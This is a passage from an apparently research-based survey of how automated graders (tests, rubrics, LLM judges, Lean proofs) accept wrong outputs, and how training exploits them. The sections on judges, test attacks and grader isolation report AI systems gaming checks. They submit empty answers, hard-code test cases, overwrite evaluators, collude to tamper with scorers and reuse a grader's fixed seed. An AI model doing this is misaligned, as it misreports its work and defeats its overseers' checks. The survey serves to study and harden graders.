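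Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted outputs. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer. When all 64 questions shared one wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and half finished below 13%. The contrast was much stronger with the group-relative method commonly used to train language models, where the share fell by about 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 with a single shared one. Giving each question its own copy of the network removed the effect of sharing a wrong answer, which is good evidence that shared parameters cause it. A strong drift penalty restored inheritance, as the theory requires, but when wrong answers were separate, this undid the useful reduction in them and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

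Even in this small setting, the direction isn't fully settled, because narrow errors also grew at the two largest learning rates with the standard optimiser. Wide acceptance doesn't guarantee growth elsewhere either. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, "let me verify" earned a pass on every question and still disappeared. Li and colleagues offer their account of the language-model results as a hypothesis. It is hard to test partly because it's unclear what counts as the same wrong answer. A program that returns True for 2000 and 2024 passes only the leap-year tests, but the habit of listing the test inputs works on any task whose tests the model can see. Every shared error in their experiment was an identical string, so the experiment can't show whether training would respond to the specific program or the general habit.

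This matters when deciding which flaws to repair first. Li and colleagues planted one widely shared wrong answer and one local wrong answer for each question, then compared repairing all the shared errors with repairing all the local ones. Both repairs removed the same number of false acceptances, and the oracle's reward ended at 97% or more in both cases. Repairing the shared errors left the model more accurate than repairing the local ones, by 8 percentage points at a low learning rate and by 38 points at a rate three times higher.

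## Coverage: the parts of the goal the oracle never checks

Even a judge that applies its criterion perfectly will pass bad outputs if the criterion leaves out part of what people want. Gupta and Joshi call this specification error. They distinguish it from verifier error, covered in the previous section, where the judge misapplies its criterion, and point out that a better judge fixes only verifier error.

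A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. Suppose one criterion is that the answer lists at least three symptoms of a disease. A judge that marks this criterion as met when the answer lists only two has made a verifier error. Now suppose an answer lists three symptoms correctly but also recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and no criterion covers doses. A judge that gives this answer full marks has followed the rubric exactly, so the fault is in the rubric.

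Suppose that 400 of 1,000 answers meet every criterion. Of these, 300 are good and 100 are bad in ways the criteria don't mention. The other 600 answers are all bad. A judge that misjudges 10% of each group accepts 420 answers. Of these, 60 miss a criterion and 90 meet every criterion but are still bad, so 36% of accepted answers are bad. A perfect judge accepts exactly the 400 that meet every criterion, of which 25% are bad, and no further work on the judge can lower that figure.

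Whether a fault is unsoundness or a gap in coverage depends on what one takes the criterion to be. The leap-year tests accept a program that gets 2100 wrong. If the criterion is "correct for every year", the tests are unsound. If it is "correct for 2023, 2024 and 2000", the tests apply it perfectly, but it leaves out every other year. The distinction hardly matters for a small test suite, since the repair is to add a test either way. It matters more when the judge checks work against a written standard, such as a rubric, a syllabus or a formal theorem, instead of directly against the goal.

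### Effort moves to what is measured

Economists encountered this problem in the design of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that standardised exams test.

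In a simple version of their model, a teacher spends $t_1$ hours a week on tested skills and $t_2$ on untested ones, and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of $a$ for each hour's worth of tested results. The teacher enjoys some teaching for its own sake, so there is some effort even without a bonus. For a worked example, let the teacher's private cost be

$$C = \tfrac12 t_1^2 + \tfrac12 t_2^2 + \tfrac12 t_1 t_2 - 6t_1 - 6t_2.$$

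The teacher chooses the hours that maximise $a t_1 - C$. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $t_1 + \tfrac12 t_2 - 6 = a$ and $t_2 + \tfrac12 t_1 - 6 = 0$, so

$$t_1 = 4 + \tfrac43 a, \qquad t_2 = 4 - \tfrac23 a.$$

Suppose an hour on tested skills is worth 1 to the pupils and an hour on untested skills is worth 3.

| Bonus | Tested hours | Untested hours | Total hours | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
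| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With a bonus of 3, the teacher works two hours longer and the measured result doubles, but the pupils are worse off. The measure here is already exact, so a more accurate exam of the same skills would not help.

When the measure is exact, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes

$$a^{*} = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

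where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of one more hour on each task, and the fraction (a ratio of second derivatives of the cost) is the amount of untested work that an extra tested hour displaces. Here it is one half, so the best bonus is $1 - 3 \times \tfrac12 = -\tfrac12$. The school would do best to penalise high scores slightly, or to pay no bonus if teachers could lower the scores at will. If untested hours were worth only 1, a bonus of $\tfrac12$ would be best. And if work on tested skills made the other teaching easier, $C_{12}$ would be negative and a bonus would increase both. Leaving something out of the measure does harm when it competes with what the measure includes.

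Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result about a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not attention to detail, and without attention to detail the job is worthless. An hour spent on punctuality tires the builder as much as an hour spent on detail. On a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes the builder put all the effort into punctuality, so a fixed wage is best. The shift is total because the model assumes that the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes. The paper also suggests dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and someone else does the rest.

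### When the omitted part falls to its minimum

The fixed wage works because the builder is willing to do some unmeasured work anyway. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a machine optimiser with no such willingness. They describe the world by $L$ attributes that people care about, each with a minimum value. People's utility $U$ increases with every attribute. They express limited resources as a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ on the state $s$, where $C$ also increases with every attribute. The machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

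Their first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above that value. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the machine could use to raise an attribute the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so the optimisation could not have settled. The argument requires the attributes to compete for resources, so that the machine can use for one what it takes from another.

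An attribute at its floor is not always a disaster, since the floor may be comfortable or the gains elsewhere may be larger. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss is certain and can be as large as you like:

- For every level $u$, the states that are feasible and have utility of at least $u$ form a compact set (closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
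- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

The first condition holds, for example, when three assumptions are true together. Utility and the constraint are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. As an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resources never rises, and it approaches zero. Raising an attribute always uses resources at or above some positive rate.

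Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a recommendation feed that has four attributes. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the proxy counts two attributes that start at 1 and omits two that start at 7.

| Each counted attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
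| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but utility stops rising once all four attributes reach 5. Neth's example of happiness and beauty has the same structure with two attributes.

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. This is hard when nobody has a full list of them. The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it should count the attributes for which a unit of resources currently adds the most utility. At the start of the example, those are the two neglected attributes. A proxy that counts them is well chosen until all four attributes are equal, and then it is out of date. The guarantee assumes that the machine wastes no resources and that people can revise the proxy faster than the machine changes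 the world.

Writing down every attribute at the start would avoid all this, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that doing so is routinely impossible, for much the same reasons that contracts between people are incomplete. Engineers can't turn everything they want into a reward that works in training. They may also have to choose between writing a fuller specification now and waiting until they know more.

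### Rubrics with a weak judge and a strong judge

A rubric is meant to improve coverage by listing many separate features of a good answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Every question had its own rubric. A language model decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

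Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and others used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers but took no part in training. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited to the policy that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
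|---|---|---|---|
| weak | medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| weak | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| strong | medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| strong | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, most of what the policy was learning to get credit for from the weak judge was missing from its answers, in the panel's view. The judge gave full credit for partly met criteria, inferred claims the answer never stated, and accepted text on the right topic in place of the specific point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many. A better judge therefore removes much of the verifier error.

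Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the same model before training. When given the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

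The make-up of the rubrics may explain the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Less than 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of something unwanted. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800 and contained more false claims. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it might mislead or ramble. But these are correlations from one run per setting, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the decline.

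Training with the weak judge reduced overall quality more than twice as much as training with the strong judge in medicine, and about five times as much in science. But even with the strong judge, the model trained in science won only 37.6% of comparisons against its untrained version.

### What if the judges are biased?

Every verdict in that comparison came from a language model, so the result could reflect the judges' tastes. A fixed preference for one model's style can't explain it alone, because the same three judges reversed their choice when the rubric was removed. But their instructions also changed. The new ones listed five dimensions, including conciseness and relevance, and told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions amount to a short rubric that penalises exactly what training had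 produced, so some of the 78.4% may come from their wording.

The comparison with human experts gives only partial reassurance. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's pass and fail marks with those of medical and science experts, using a score that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure, the panel is no better than GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge it was supposed to check. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may just reflect disagreements between equally good graders. The experts also marked individual criteria, so their marks don't test the overall preferences behind the 78.4%.

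Other evidence makes it less likely that bias explains the whole effect. Language-model judges are better known for favouring long answers, but here they preferred the short ones. The pattern also appeared, though more weakly, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. When the judges didn't see the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the questions where most of them agreed, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. On the physicians' rubrics, the trained model's score rose from about 0.21 to 0.31. Those rubrics give more weight to faults, but they too mostly reward things that are present.

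The study is good evidence that a policy can satisfy a competently applied rubric while getting worse by another reasonable standard, but it does not establish that doctors or patients would prefer the untrained model. A blind comparison by physicians would test that directly.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also finds that training scores and independent scores diverge on medical and science rubrics, and attributes this to reward hacking rather than judge bias. Its proposed method omits a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. This could make the existing criteria harder to game, but it can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

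### Proving the wrong theorem

Formal proof separates the two faults more cleanly, because the judge has no tastes. The proof assistant Lean leaves almost no room for verifier error, so what remains is the gap between the formal statement and what its author meant. (People and programs can also attack the checking software itself, which is a problem of resistance.)

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of formal statements that researchers use to test theorem-proving models. Some statements left out a condition or part of the problem. One included the inequality to be proved but omitted the part of the original problem that required determining when the two sides are equal. Others were wrong because of Lean's conventions. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a statement such as $a - b + b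 = a$ is false when $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 3.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. An earlier version of one problem in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, contained a condition that nothing could satisfy. A short proof of the theorem was therefore valid without involving any combinatorics.

Automated checks can catch some of these cases. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. A statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted this check. Its translation back into ordinary language had looked faithful, and reviewers found the contradiction only when they examined the proof.

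The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues produced 4,833 findings. This count is not an error rate, because the audit covers 13 versions of the five collections, many of them overlapping, and most findings are warnings about possible faults, such as an unguarded division by zero. A program could certify the defect in 398 cases. Half of those came from one collection, ProverBench, which declared statements as axioms, so a solver could "prove" them by citing them.

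Defects of this kind can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores, and repairing those in the ProofNet collection lowered the models' scores. A solver may find such a weakness before any person does. An AI system called Aristotle solved problem 124 of the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a formal version that was easier than the problem Erdős had in mind.

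Lean removes nearly all doubt about the proof, but checking whether the statement is faithful still requires a fallible judge. On 92 problems chosen because their errors were already known, GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its flags were correct, so people still have to read the statement.

### A second exam in the same subject

Nobody can formally state a goal such as reading well. Education researchers can instead find out what an exam leaves out by giving pupils a second exam in the same subject that nobody has a reason to prepare for.

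RAND, an American research institute, used this approach in a series of studies of high-stakes testing, several of them by Daniel Koretz and colleagues. Kentucky's pupils had made large gains on a new state test, and RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* examined whether the gains reflected learning or inflated scores. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) surveyed the state's teachers, who attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

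*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the Texas state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and its results affected how Texas evaluated teachers, while the NAEP had no consequences for anyone. Klein and colleagues expressed gains in standard deviations so that the tests' different scales would not matter. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test, depending on the group of pupils. On the NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, at most about half the smallest gain on the state test.

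If pupils had become better readers, both scores should have risen by similar amounts, whereas learning the state test's recurring question formats would raise only the state score. The share of the state gain that carries over to the other test is therefore a rough measure of how much of the improvement extends beyond the state test. In Texas, that share was between a quarter and a half.

The comparison is only a rough measure because the two exams also differ in what they are meant to cover. Some of the gain that didn't carry over to the NAEP may be real learning of material on the Texas syllabus that the NAEP doesn't test. Cheating would also widen the gap, but it isn't a coverage problem. We can't attribute the whole NAEP gain to Texas's testing programme either, since reading scores were rising across the country.

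The NAEP can cover more material than one sitting would allow, because each pupil answers only a sample of its questions. By contrast, Texas wrote new questions for its own test every year but kept their format and content very similar. The NAEP is useful as a check only as long as schools have no reason to prepare for it, as they would have if Texas had tied teachers' pay to NAEP scores.

### Planting bugs to test the tests

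Software engineers can run a similar comparison with extra tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025) studied repairs that three AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python projects. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the repairs that the benchmark had accepted failed. They then used a language model to write tests that would distinguish each repair from the developers' own, and found different behaviour in 29.6% of accepted repairs. A repair can behave differently and still be correct, but of 77 such repairs that they inspected, 28.6% were certainly incorrect.

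One of these repairs was for a geometry library that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain option was off. The AI tool's repair disabled the check whenever that option was off, so the library no longer reported coordinates that really were imaginary. No test in the benchmark covered imaginary coordinates with the option off.

Mutation testing looks for such gaps without waiting for a bad repair. Engineers take a program that they believe is correct, plant small bugs in it one at a time, and run the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test catches. Here are eight ways of altering the correct leap-year function, checked with the tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000:

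| Planted bug | Mutants | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| reverse one of the three comparisons | 3 | 3 |
| swap "and" with "or", or "or" with "and" | 2 | 2 |
| replace one of the three conditions with True | 3 | 1 |

The score is 75%. The two survivors both treat every fourth year as a leap year, which is the honest bug from the first section. They show the engineer that a test for 2100 is missing, and adding it catches both and raises the score to 100%. In larger programs the score is seldom that high, because some planted changes don't affect what the program does and no test can catch them.

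Even with a perfect mutation score, the four tests accept the program that just lists 2000 and 2024. Mutants are small edits to a correct program, chosen because programmers tend to make small mistakes. A program written to recognise the tests differs from the correct one by much more than a small edit, so the score is very weak evidence of whether the tests would reject it.

The original program is also the score's standard of correctness. Suppose a historian uses the function to date medieval documents. Before the calendar reform of 1582, every fourth year was a leap year, including 1500, but the function returns False for 1500. Every mutant is an altered copy of that function, and an engineer who uses the original to work out the expected results will write a test that requires the wrong answer.

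## Resistance to inputs chosen to fool the oracle

Planted bugs resemble the mistakes that programmers make by accident, but an optimiser can produce any wrong output that scores well. The false acceptance rate on accidental mistakes therefore needs a companion figure. The worst-case false acceptance rate is the highest rate at which any producer of wrong outputs gets them accepted:

$$\rho^{+}_{\max} = \max_{W \in \mathcal{W}} \; \Pr_{y \sim W}\left[\text{the oracle accepts } y\right].$$

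Each producer $W$ is a distribution over wrong outputs, and $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of producers under consideration. The average rate is the same probability for a single producer, usually the model or group of people that wrote the test sample.

### From 1% to nearly 100%

Suppose an oracle accepts 100 of 10,000 wrong answers, or 1%, and all 100 contain the same odd formatting, which the oracle mishandles. A producer that adds this formatting to every wrong answer gets all of them accepted. The flaw is easy to find. Someone who submits ordinary wrong answers and watches the verdicts needs 100 tries on average to get one accepted, and has a 95% chance of succeeding within 300. They can then repeat whatever worked.

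If the errors were random instead, and the oracle accepted any wrong answer with an independent 1% chance on each attempt, no producer could find a wrong answer with a better chance of acceptance, so the worst-case error rate would equal the average.

If $\mathcal{W}$ includes every conceivable producer, an oracle that always gives the same verdict on the same output has a worst case of either 0% or 100% on any one question. The worst case is 100% if the oracle accepts even one wrong answer. Figures in between arise when the producers have limited knowledge or a limited budget, or when the figure is an average over many questions, only some of which have a flaw the producers can find.

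Limiting optimisation pressure also keeps down the rate of accepted wrong outputs. If an optimiser can raise the probability of any output by at most a factor of $k$, it can raise the share of accepted wrong outputs by at most the same factor. For best-of-N, $k$ is N. If one output in a thousand is wrong but the oracle accepts it, best-of-32 can raise that share to at most 3.2%, while a long training run can multiply it by a thousand.

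According to *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), an acceptance should multiply the odds that an answer is right by the oracle's true acceptance rate divided by its false acceptance rate. This factor is 100 for an oracle that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. The rule assumes that the oracle's errors don't depend on how the answer was produced. When the producer knows the formatting trick, wrong answers pass as often as right ones, so the factor is 1 and an acceptance is no evidence that the answer is right.

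### Rules that reject too much and models that accept too much

In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied checkers that decide whether a model's answer to a maths problem matches the answer key. They built a set of 8,000 examples and used GPT-4o as the trusted oracle, after finding that it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 200.

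A rule-based checker applies handwritten rules about which expressions are equal. More than 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and a larger share on harder problem sets.

A model-based checker is a language model that reads the answer and the key, so it can recognise equivalences that no rule covers, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". Huang and colleagues applied a rule-based checker first, then had a small language model reconsider only the answers that the rules had rejected. Training with this combination raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six benchmarks from 39.8 to 58.3, compared with 55.1 for training with rules alone.

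They then fine-tuned the small judge, which made it more accurate on fixed data. But about 450 iterations into training the policy, the reward from this judge rose sharply while GPT-4o's verdicts showed no matching improvement. The policy had learned to submit single characters or long stretches of meaningless text. Its accuracy then fell and the run collapsed.

To see how widespread the weakness was, Huang and colleagues wrote several kinds of deceptive wrong answers and tried them on a range of judges. The table compares the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers that the rules had rejected with the success rate of the most effective of six kinds of attack.

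| Judge | Acceptances that were right | Right answers accepted | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| small judge before fine-tuning | 68% | 49% | 25.5% |
| the same judge after fine-tuning | 73% | 62% | 35.0% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 79% | 62% | 0.4% |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 1.1% |

The fine-tuned judge and xVerify-0.5B are about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but the fine-tuned judge was fooled up to 35% of the time and xVerify-0.5B almost never. This may be because the xVerify models return a verdict directly, while the others first write out their reasoning, which text inside the answer can steer. But Huang and colleagues modelled their attacks on what had fooled their own judge, which reasons before deciding, so different attacks might work better against xVerify. Training also may not find the attacks that a judge is vulnerable to.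 The original small judge accepted up to a quarter of the deceptive answers, yet the training run that used it stayed stable.

Rule-based checkers have their own exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a checker that accepts answers off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more. They also describe a logic benchmark on which models had to state a general rule. The checker tested only whether the output labelled the examples correctly, and one model just listed the labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks. This is the same cheat as in the leap-year example, and here a deterministic program accepted it.

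### Judges that accept almost nothing

The crudest way to try to fool a judge is to submit an answer with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave superficial, nearly empty answers to language models that judge by comparing an answer with a key. According to Gupta and Joshi, o1 accepted 6.0% of them on average and GPT-4o 14.6%, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. The highest acceptance rate in any single case was 95.1%. All four models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current judges, but they show that a judge good enough for everyday marking can still accept nearly empty answers.

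*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that larger judges were not reliably harder to fool, and that medium-sized ones may offer a better balance of accuracy and robustness. Asking a judge to reason step by step did not reliably help either. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions, so that it only compared the answer with the key, cut false acceptances considerably.

If the policy can find such a weakness during training, it may stop answering altogether. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which 94% of outputs became the same contentless phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematical problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs and within about 170 steps.

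Adding judges helps less than expected because different models tend to make the same mistakes. According to a study in the same survey, nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

### The same tests against two attackers

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily an attacker can get wrong code past real test suites. The audit covered 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two Python projects. For each task, Rajan gave a language model the problem description, the tests to pass and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and asked it for up to three fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem.

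Passing the tests doesn't show whether a repair is correct, so Rajan compared each passing repair with the developers' version, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counts as hackable if at least one passing repair behaves differently from the developers' version. The stronger attacker went through the tasks three times, so its rows give ranges and averages.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing repair | Hackable tasks | Differs on an input the problem describes |
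|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31–33 | 28–29 (57.8%) | 9–12 (21.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 22–28 | 14–18 (32.0%) | 3–7 (10.2%) |

One of the wrong repairs set security options only for the exact file names in the test. Another changed its behaviour if it detected that one of two test functions was running.

The tests were identical in every row, but a better attacker raised the hackable share from 22.4% to 57.8%. Of the 49 tasks, 35 (71%) were hacked in at least one of the stronger attacker's three runs. A robustness figure therefore depends on both the oracle and the attacker, and means little unless the attacker is named. In the definition above, replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 enlarges $\mathcal{W}$, so the maximum over it can only stay the same or rise.

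The comparison with the reference matters just as much. Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them it did so only with the developers' own repair or a trivially reworded copy. An earlier version of the paper counted all 14, and Gupta and Joshi, among others, still quote its figure as 28.5%. The problem is worse when the attacker can't see the reference. In that case, 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing "exploits" were the right repair, presumably because the shortest code that passes is often the real fix, or because the model remembered it.

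These rates could be higher than the true error rates, since a repair can differ from the reference and still be valid. Rajan read Sonnet 4's passing repairs and found at least one clear hack in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). The attackers also saw part of the reference, which a model in training would not. The rates could also be too low, since a different attacker or more attempts might succeed on tasks where these attacks failed.

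Tests that an attack can fool may still pass few wrong repairs when nobody asks the model to cheat. On DeepSWE, a newer set of programming tasks, a single round of attacks got wrong repairs past the tests on 9 of 112 tasks. When Rajan checked 1,344 passing repairs by the leading models on that benchmark's public ranking, only 12 (0.9%) were wrong. The share was higher in data that developers had used to train a coding model, which included only repairs that passed the tests. Of 873 repairs checked, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on an input that the problem described. A model reviewed those cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. No person labelled these cases, and including a second model's review gives a figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on how the two reviews are combined.

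A grader may still accept wrong outputs even if an attack fails to fool it. An agent with an hour per task failed to fool any of 61 graders for scientific problems. Rajan then systematically damaged correct outputs for 40 such tasks by rescaling the numbers or replacing them with invalid values. Five of the 40 graders accepted at least one clearly wrong output. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table.

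### The same scenarios with different agents

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports how often each of 20 models cheated on the same 25 ordinary tasks. As of early December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. At the high end of the range, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

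These scenarios would give misleading results more than half the time if used to score Gemini 3.8 Flash, but an engineer who had tried them only with GPT-6.2 Astra might conclude that they were nearly impossible to cheat on.

The rates only approximate false acceptance rates, because they count actions that cross a boundary, such as freeing disk space by deleting a file that another team was using, as well as tricks on the scorer. They also depend on both ability and inclination, since nobody told the agents to cheat. A low rate may mean that the model couldn't find the loophole or that it found it and didn't use it, and further training against the same scorer could change either. The margins are also wide, since each variant was repeated only five times. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% around Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1%.

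### Keeping the grader out of reach

The analysis so far applies only if the optimiser cannot change the oracle. If it can, the quality of the oracle's criterion no longer matters. For example, an agent that is given the leap-year task and write access to the test folder can delete the tests, change the expected results or replace the program that reports them. It could then make even a suite that checks all 400 years accept any program, so the worst-case false acceptance rate is 100%.

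Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite its evaluator. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of its outputs and solved 1.2% of the programming problems. In such runs, early attempts at tampering tend to fail, and the model returns to honest solutions for a while before tampering succeeds. This happens most readily when honest solutions earn little reward. Write access doesn't always lead to tampering. In a separate study, only two of eight models learned to rewrite the tests when their earlier training hadn't shown them how. But larger models also attempt tampering outside the laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had worked together on ways to fool or tamper with a benchmark's automated scorer.

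The remedy is to run a clean copy of the grader on the agent's finished work, in an environment the agent can't write to. The agent's read access also needs limits. In Rajan's attacks on recent versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line, the only attackers to succeed had read the grader's code. One of them noticed that the grader generated its secret text from a fixed starting number, and used that number to generate the same text.

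Separation is harder for programs than for most other outputs, because the tests have to run the program they judge. The repair that looked for a running test function could do so only because it ran together with the tests. Separation also does not change what counts as passing, so the program that lists 2000 and 2024 still passes the three leap-year tests when the tests run on another machine.

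### What hardening removes

Hardening an oracle means finding inputs that fool it and changing the oracle to reject them. Gupta and Joshi and Rajan report several large improvements:

| Oracle and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| language-model judge: mean false acceptances during training | 655 | 42 |
| graders for agents that use tools: rate of exploits | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Terminal-Bench graders: success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 12.1% |

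In the first case, researchers fine-tuned the judge on inputs that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses that such inputs had caused. But they searched again and found new inputs that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a judge retrained on a large set of cut-off answers labelled as wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, it accepted near-empty answers just 0.1% of the time, but this was measured only on fixed data, and nobody had tested the judge as a reward.

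The formatting example shows why repairs usually leave some weakness. Suppose they cut the average false acceptance rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A blind search then needs about 10,000 tries to find a false acceptance instead of 100. That may be enough protection against an attacker who pays for each attempt, but it is little protection against a training run like DeepSeek-R1's, with its 5.3 million verdicts. The worst-case false acceptance rate stays at 100% until the last reachable flaw is fixed.

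Trying to fix an oracle can also damage it. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong repairs the audit had found. Of the 105 new tests that ran to a clear result, 61.9% failed on the developers' correct repair. Some imported a module from the wrong place, and one checked for the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding such a test to the suite replaces a false acceptance with a false rejection and may make the task impossible.

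A second language model judged whether each new test would block its target. Running the tests could settle 61 of its positive verdicts, and only 31 were correct. In one round it declared seven of eight hackable tasks repaired, when in fact one was. (The earlier version of the paper relied on such verdicts, so its count of nine repaired tasks out of eleven, which Gupta and Joshi repeat, no longer stands.)

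Rajan's later procedure ran the reference repair and the wrong repair against each new test, and kept the test only if the reference passed and the wrong one failed. This gave a working test for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in the training data. Each test is sure to block the wrong repair it was written for, but it may miss later ones. In SWE-bench Pro V2, for example, a single round of attacks found exploits on 23 of the 100 tasks sampled, even though the maintainers had repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks before its release.

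### A small kernel and several checkers

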